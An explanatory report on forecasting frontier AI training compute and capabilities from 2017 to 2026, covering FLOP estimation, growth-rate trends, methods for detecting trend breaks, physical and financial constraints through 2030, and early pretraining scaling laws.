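# Forecasting the compute and capabilities of frontier AI models, 2017 to 2026: which scaling trends held and which broke

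## What is being forecast, and when does a trend count as broken?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Since about 2017, researchers have measured how much computation goes into training them and how well they do on tests, fitted lines to the measurements, and extended the lines into the future. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, so a company that orders one is relying on a forecast of what models will need by then. Safety policy has started to use the same measurements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to base shared safety standards on one of them, how well a model predicts text.

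### How a frontier model is made and used

Nearly all of these models are large neural networks built on the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A network has billions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Pachocki describes the result as a compressor of data, or equivalently a predictor, and regards most other techniques in the field as ways of using it.

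The score for this stage is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over every position in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. If that probability were always one half, the loss would be 0.69. At one quarter it would be 1.39, and at one it would be zero. Testers use text held out of training because a model could otherwise do well by memorizing.

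Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and on human judgments of which answer is better. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks that a computer can check, such as math problems or programs with tests, and training reinforces the successful attempts. Post-training produced reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

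Inference is the use of a trained model. Its cost depends on how many tokens the model writes, and a user can often get a better answer by paying for the model to work longer. A harness is software that gives the model tools, files and repeated attempts. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access it, and the harness lets it apply that knowledge. A published test score reflects training, inference and the harness together, so a rise in scores could come from any of them.

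### Counting compute

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. For a Transformer, a simple approximation gives the total for a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the model forward takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP.

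Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 7 trillion tokens, so Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10¹²), or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its successor three months later was almost the same size but was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running a model requires only the forward pass, so Qwen2-72B uses about 144 billion FLOP for each token it generates. It would have to generate about 21 trillion tokens for its inference compute to match its training compute.

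The formula's accuracy depends on the counts of active parameters and training tokens, which the leading labs mostly no longer publish. For OpenAI's o4-mini, Epoch AI gives only a probable ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP. It guesses that 10 to 30 billion parameters are active on each token. Even with 30 billion, the model would have needed more than 55 trillion training tokens to reach the ceiling, which Epoch AI thinks unlikely. Post-training compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI is confident that the base run of Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but for the reasoning version it had to assume that post-training added anywhere from 1% to 100% of that. So the high estimate can be about double the low one even when the pretraining compute is well understood.

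### Converting growth rates

Writers express exponential growth as a yearly factor, a doubling time, or orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. A quantity that grows by a factor of *g* each year grows by log₁₀ *g* orders of magnitude a year and doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g* months. A doubling time of *m* months means a yearly factor of 2^(12/*m*).

| Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
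|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.7 years | 7× |
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months | 98× |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6 months | 1,024× |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 3,125× |
| 11.5× | 1.06 | 3.4 months | about 200,000× |

Doubling times are easy to misjudge because small differences compound. Shortening the doubling time from 5.2 months to 3.4 multiplies the outcome after five years by more than sixty. Even the difference between 4× and 5× growth a year, which is within the error of many published estimates, becomes a factor of three over the same period.

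### Inputs, loss and capabilities

Forecasts in this field concern quantities of different kinds, and arguments often go wrong by sliding from one kind to another.

Inputs are the compute, money and chips that developers use, and they grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, while training costs have grown only 3.5× a year. Cheaper computation accounts for most of that gap, since a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49× as much performance each year as the year before since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2.

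Pretraining loss measures the result of the first stage of training and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Capabilities are what the finished model can do, and two measures recur in the literature. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks. The time horizon, from the evaluation organization METR, is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured as the time a human expert would need.

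Compute can grow at a steady exponential rate while loss falls more and more slowly. Under the scaling laws that relate the two, each further fivefold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before. Better algorithms or data can also lower loss without any extra compute.

Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4, of March 2023, and GPT-5.2, of December 2025, based on a chart that OpenAI published in November 2026. Epoch AI scores the two models at 126 and 153 on ECI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares a closer pair, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The loss comparison for GPT-4 needs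 some care, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this. However, the distortion would have to be large to account for 27 points of ECI.

In 2026 the mismatch ran the other way. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell about seven times faster from February 2026 than before. ECI has no such break. METR researchers have suggested that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Judged by loss alone, progress nearly stopped from 2023 to 2025 and then surged, but ECI shows neither change.

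### Held, broken or unmeasurable

A trend has held if later data match a projection made beforehand. The projection has to come first because anyone can draw a line through existing data. The growth of training compute is one trend that held. Epoch AI estimated it at about 4× a year in 2022, and at 4× to 5× two years later, with many more models in the database.

A trend has broken if its rate changes lastingly and by more than noise or a change in measuring method can explain. Among models without reasoning training, the best available model's ECI rose about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to June 2026 gives roughly 144, but Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162. A short lull does not count as a break. No model in Epoch AI's data beat Claude Fable 5 over the following two months, by which time the newer, steeper trend line had reached 164.5. But the 90% prediction interval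 around that line ran from about 161 to 170, so a best score of 162 was still consistent with the trend.

A change in how capabilities are measured can look like a break in the trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps two versions of its measure, and the current one uses a larger set of tasks. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of nine minutes under the old version and has one of four minutes under the new. A chart that mixed the two would show a change in the trend even if AI progress had stayed the same.

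Finally, a trend counts as unmeasurable, rather than held or broken, if the test used to track it stopped working before the trend broke. Once every new model scores near 100% on a benchmark, the benchmark can no longer register improvement, so flat scores are not evidence of a plateau in capabilities. Time horizons are approaching a similar limit. The science-communication group Globaia gives METR's estimate for April 2026 as roughly 17 hours and adds that METR flags anything above 16 hours as less reliable. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

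Whether a trend counts as broken can depend on the quantity, the period and the measure. For example, the claim that AI progress sped up in 2024 is true of ECI but false of OpenAI's pretraining loss.

### Detecting a break with a two-segment fit

The usual statistical tool compares one straight line with two that meet at a kink:

*y* = *a* + *b·t* + *c* · max(0, *t* − *τ*)

Here *t* is the date, *b* is the slope before the break date *τ*, and *c* is the change in slope after it. Epoch AI applied this formula to ECI data from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the models that beat every earlier one, which left 17 of 149. It then tried 5,000 candidate break dates, fitted the two segments for each, and chose the date with the smallest total squared error, April 8, 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

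A line with a kink always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a fair comparison has to penalize its extra flexibility. Epoch AI used two standard scores that do this, AIC and BIC, where lower is better. The kinked line scored 43.6 on AIC, against 48.8 for the straight line, and 47.0 on BIC, against 50.4. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the 17 data points 2,000 times, the kinked line still scored lower about 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

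That is decent evidence of a speedup but weak evidence about its size and date. The 90% interval runs from 1.3× to 3.1× for the speedup and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. The second interval ends before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, although Epoch AI links the acceleration to them. A likely reason is that the fit requires the segments to meet. The first reasoning models were about four points above the old line, and without a jump, the steep segment has to start early to reach them. Searching thousands of dates also gives the kinked line many chances to fit noise, but AIC and BIC count that search as only one extra parameter.

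A kinked line can fit better than a straight one without proving that the trend broke, since a smooth curve that bends upward might fit as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight shapes, including exponential and hyperbolic curves, by how well each predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of four measures, but on any single measure several other accelerating curves came close. On the fourth, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best, but there was only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, too few to rule out a break. OpenAI's loss series is also short, with 13 models in total and less than a year of data after the break.

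A fit also cannot identify what caused a break. The frontier's slope changes when a faster-moving company takes the lead. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the 2024 break in ECI was OpenAI's alone, and that Anthropic's models had a similar break only in late 2025. *gw's Shortform* (2026) proposes that the 2026 break in loss occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. If that is right, extending the steep segment would be a mistake, even if it fits the data well.

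### The models, 2017 to 2026

The models below appear repeatedly in the trends. The ECI scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, which start in 2023. The last two models had both been released by November 17, 2026, when the programmer Willison (2026) compared their reception.

| Date | Model | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer (the design) | Google | – |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | – |
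| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | – |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla; GPT-3.5 | DeepMind; OpenAI | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 129 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview, an early reasoning model | OpenAI | 136 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 138 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153 |
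| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 159 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162 |
| By November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra; Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenAI; Anthropic | – |

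## How fast has training compute grown, and can it continue?

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), the best-known early estimate, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The post's main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the boom in deep neural networks, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much compute to train as AlexNet.

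The trend covered only 15 systems, but the individual estimates were fairly solid. OpenAI counted the operations directly where a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming the chips ran at 33% of their peak speed. For AlexNet, which trained for five to six days on two graphics chips (GPUs), counting operations gave 0.0054 petaFLOP/s-days and the chip method gave 0.0058. (One petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with a 300,000-fold rise.

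OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a run, that physics would limit the chips' efficiency, and that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would continue. But the hardware for the largest runs at the time cost less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI therefore thought the growth could continue for several more years, and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon.

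### Why the 3.4-month trend failed

The 3.4-month doubling trend stopped almost immediately. AlphaGo Zero took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Doubling that every 3.4 months gives about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP by July 2025, and OpenAI's rounder figure of tenfold growth a year gives about 10³¹. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run at that point, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both projections were therefore too high by a factor of at least 20,000.

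Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero overstates the trend's prediction, though, because AlphaGo Zero lay well above the fitted line. In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) put the trendline at 20,000 petaFLOP/s-days for May 2020. Extending their line to July 2025 gives about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, still almost a thousand times too high.

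Doubts about the trend came early. Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth rate "astoundingly fast" and asked what would follow if it continued. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports that Lyzhov (2021) added seven later models to OpenAI's dataset and found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

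Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of staying on the trend using Google's rental prices for its own AI chips, about $450 per petaFLOP/s-day. If prices stayed constant, a single training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027, because training compute would double about seven times for each halving of its price. Chip supply would also limit growth, since by the end of 2025 training one model would require every AI chip in every cloud data center for three years.

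Training compute grew so fast before 2018 because it started from a very low level. According to OpenAI, most results up to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and large-scale ones up to 2016 used 10 to 100. Researchers could multiply those numbers cheaply at first, but could not keep doing so. Epoch AI tentatively offers a similar explanation, that growth slowed because training runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

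Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last. But they expected future progress to come far more from efficiency than from added compute, and they underestimated how much developers would spend. They calculated that a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, their stand-in for GPT-4, would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

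### Growth of four to five times a year

Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems, several times more than anyone before them. Compute for most models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, a few large companies trained models with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the existing trend, and compute for these largest models doubled about every ten months. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI and Lyzhov disagreed because each fitted a single line to both groups. Drawing a line from the smaller models up to the largest ones makes the jump look like rapid growth, while a line drawn among the first of the largest models shows almost no growth.

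The paper acknowledges that it sorted models into the two groups partly by intuition, and the large group had only 16 models. That group's ten-month doubling time has also proved too long. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, it gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by July 2025, less than a twentieth of Grok 4's training compute.

In 2024, with three times as much data, Epoch AI simplified its definition of a frontier model to one that was among the ten largest by compute when it came out. By that definition, compute grew 4.2× a year after 2018. This figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which spent most of their compute on simulating games. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3×. Language models grew faster, at 9.5× a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but much of that growth was catching up to the overall frontier. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about 5× a year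 after they reached it in mid-2020. Epoch AI recommended 4× to 5× a year as a summary of past growth and as the baseline for forecasts.

| Estimate | Models covered | Period | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | Largest models | 2018–2020 | Under 1.4× | Over 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
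| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at any date | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

The newest figure has a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, so the last two rows are compatible.

Epoch AI checked its range by projecting forward from GPT-3. At 4× a year, training compute would have reached 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release and 4 × 10²⁵ by the release of Google's Gemini Ultra nine months later. The estimates for those models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. Both models were already in the data, so later models are a fairer test. Growth of 4× to 5× a year from Gemini Ultra in December 2023 gives 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, and Grok 4 falls inside that range. For the largest known run, the trend held for at least 14 months after Epoch AI published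 it.

Compute grew much more slowly among the best-performing models, which were often not the ones trained with the most compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

### Estimating compute that developers do not disclose

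All of these comparisons depend on estimates made from outside the companies. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods. The first choice is to count operations from the number of parameters and training tokens. When those are missing, the hardware can stand in for them:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

OpenAI reported that one version of its image model ImageGPT trained for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of peak speed because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Assuming 30%, the training run used about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

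For models with neither kind of information, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of known models and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

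The benchmark method also does not work for reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on how long they run before answering. Using its estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores would be circular, so Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such analyses.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be. It is 90% sure that a "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The table shows how the evidence varies across the models that define the trend.

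| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Secondhand reports of hardware and duration |
| Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and training tokens |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, training time and company statements |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Scaled up from Grok 3, using company statements |

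The GPT-4.5 figure looks low. It is only three times the estimate for GPT-4, but OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the project was "aiming for another 10x jump" (quoted in *GPT 4.5*). A tenfold jump would put the model at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million, and warns that xAI's statements are often vague. To reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those hours, each chip would have had to run at about 56% of its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. At the more usual 30 to 50%, the total would be between 2.7 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, unless xAI did part of the training in faster, less precise arithmetic. Errors of this size matter little over five years of 5× annual growth, but they make it hard to detect a slowdown within a single year.

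### GPT-5 and the missing figures for 2026

OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT generation than for the one before. Continuing this pattern with GPT-5 would have required 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier.

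Epoch AI attributes the reversal to post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, and with the new techniques OpenAI could have matched its performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more experiments and more training data, and OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were consistently ahead in coding.

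This account of OpenAI's motives is an outsider's reconstruction, and the tenfold reduction in compute is a rough estimate from limited data. The estimate also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

Epoch AI predicted that growth would resume with GPT-6, because developers were scaling up reasoning training so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and they could then expand it only by making the whole run bigger. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that prediction yet. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. If growth had continued at 4× to 5× a year, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. A developer may well have trained a model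 that size without disclosing it, and Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. So the trend in the largest run can't be measured after mid-2025, and the dashboard's 5× a year mainly describes 2020 to 2025.

In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. At a growth rate of 5× a year from Grok 4, training compute would have passed that threshold by the end of 2025.

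### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

A training run's compute depends on how many chips it uses, how fast they are and how long they run. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor from 2018 on. The number of chips grew 1.69× a year, the speed of each chip 1.41× and training time 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about two-fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The three factors multiply to 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one factor.

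Faster chips are not necessarily cheaper per operation, so the relevant measure for costs is performance per dollar, which has risen 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the total computing performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by inflation-adjusted spending on them. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Lohn and Musser had seen a similar lull, when the leading chip of 2020 offered only 5% more FLOP per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Forecasts that extrapolate from one of these lulls will be too pessimistic.

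Longer runs are the factor with the clearest limit. Suppose a company wants the best possible model on a fixed date. If it starts earlier, it can train for longer, but it commits itself to older chips and algorithms. Let *L* be the length of the run in years and *g* the combined rate at which chips and algorithms improve. The value of the run is then proportional to

*L* × e^(−*gL*)

which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3× a year and hardware progress at 1.35×. That makes *g* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

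Training for slightly longer than the best length loses little. By the same formula, a 12-month run delivers about 6% less than a run of the best length, and an 18-month run about 30% less. The best length also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody knows precisely. If algorithms improved 6× a year, the best length would fall to under six months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the best length is 6 to 14 months. Developers can reduce the hardware part of the trade-off by adding new chips mid-run, though that takes engineering effort.

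Since 2020, training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by about 1.4× a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their maximum length around May 2027, give or take two years. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up for it, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could compensate by using more chips, spread across several sites if necessary. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one was large enough, and Google did the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

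### Can growth continue to 2030?

Predictions of when growth will end have varied widely. Around the time Lohn and Musser expected a slowdown within two or three years, Epoch AI was running projections in which compute kept doubling every six months for another 8 to 18 years. In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether growth of 4× a year could last through 2030. It considered four possible constraints: electric power, chip manufacturing, the supply of training data, and delays in moving data between chips. Power and chips looked like the biggest obstacles, but Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by then. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4, as the news site The Decoder pointed out.

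Starting from Grok 4, the largest training run would need to grow by only about 3× a year to reach that level by the end of 2030.

The delays set a limit because training proceeds in steps. The chips process a batch of text, combine their results and update the model before they start the next batch. Adding chips speeds up the calculations within a step but does not shorten the time that messages take to travel. Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) found that these delays begin to constrain training at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and make runs larger than 2 × 10³¹ FLOP impossible. The lower threshold is a tenth of the run that Epoch AI had judged feasible three months earlier. Much larger batches might raise it, since they reduce the number of steps.

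Data centers have so far kept pace with the growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026, the record holder was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, xAI's successor, with computing power equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilization, the whole site could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, nine times the compute used to train Grok 4.

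Microsoft's planned Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027, according to Lee (2025) in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. At that rate, the site could do about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months. If training compute grows 4× a year from Grok 4, it will reach that level in September 2028, when a nine-month run started at the end of 2027 would finish. A single site could therefore keep the trend going until then, if its owner devoted all of it to one model.

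Electricity supply has not stopped the build-out either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data-center capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, quadrupling in each of those years, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The shortage of training text is better discussed with the scaling laws, because it has more to do with how models learn from data.

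Chip supply has grown more slowly than training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold per quarter rose about 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and buyers may be between chip generations. Quarterly figures can also be uneven. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

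Training runs can grow faster than chip sales for a long time because each one uses a tiny share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, data centers worldwide were running AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s. If all of them could have worked on one model, they would have matched Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours in about 15 hours. OpenAI's fleet, at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, would have needed six days. The final training run is limited mostly by the company's other uses for its chips. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving customers and research in 2025, and experiments used most of its research compute in 2024.

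A company's total compute is therefore a better guide than its latest model to how large a training run it could carry out. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. These total 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. The uncertainty is large, especially for Google and Meta, which use the same chips for advertising, recommendations and cloud customers.

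The leading labs can keep increasing their compute faster than the industry until there are no more chips to take over from other companies. Anthropic has already agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. In a simple projection, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would hold about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, the two companies could grow only about as fast as the industry.

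Money may become a constraint sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected frontier developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024 and up to $10 billion within the following two years, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). On public evidence, that was too high, since Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025. Training costs have been rising 3.5× a year, and at that rate a run would cost $10 billion around the end of 2027. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in total on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI), so a run of that size would have left nothing that quarter for serving customers or running experiments.

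The companies that build the data centers also face financial limits. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth would depend on savings or outside finance. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leading labs have used up their headroom, that spending would have to more than double every year to keep their compute growing at 4× a year. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

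*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. In a milder slowdown, with the largest run growing only as fast as chip sales do now (2.5× a year, starting from Grok 4), it would still reach about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2030, or 40% of what Epoch AI estimated in 2024 would be feasible.

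## What do pretraining scaling laws predict?

A pretraining scaling law is a formula that relates training compute to pretraining loss. Researchers fit it to many small training runs, then use it to estimate the loss of a much larger run before paying for it. This estimate is the first step in predicting whether more compute will produce a better model.

### The first power laws

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows in machine translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they cut the training set into pieces, each roughly double the size of the last, and searched for the model that did best on each piece. This took about 50 years of GPU time.

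In all four fields the error followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data multiplied the error by the same factor. For next-word prediction models trained on 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word corpus, loss was proportional to data^(−0.066). Doubling the text cut the loss by about 4.4%, and halving the loss would have taken about 39,000 times as much text. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper.

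Three years later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) did the same for Transformers. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape hardly affected loss. When compute was allocated optimally, loss fell in proportion to compute^(−0.050), or about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute.

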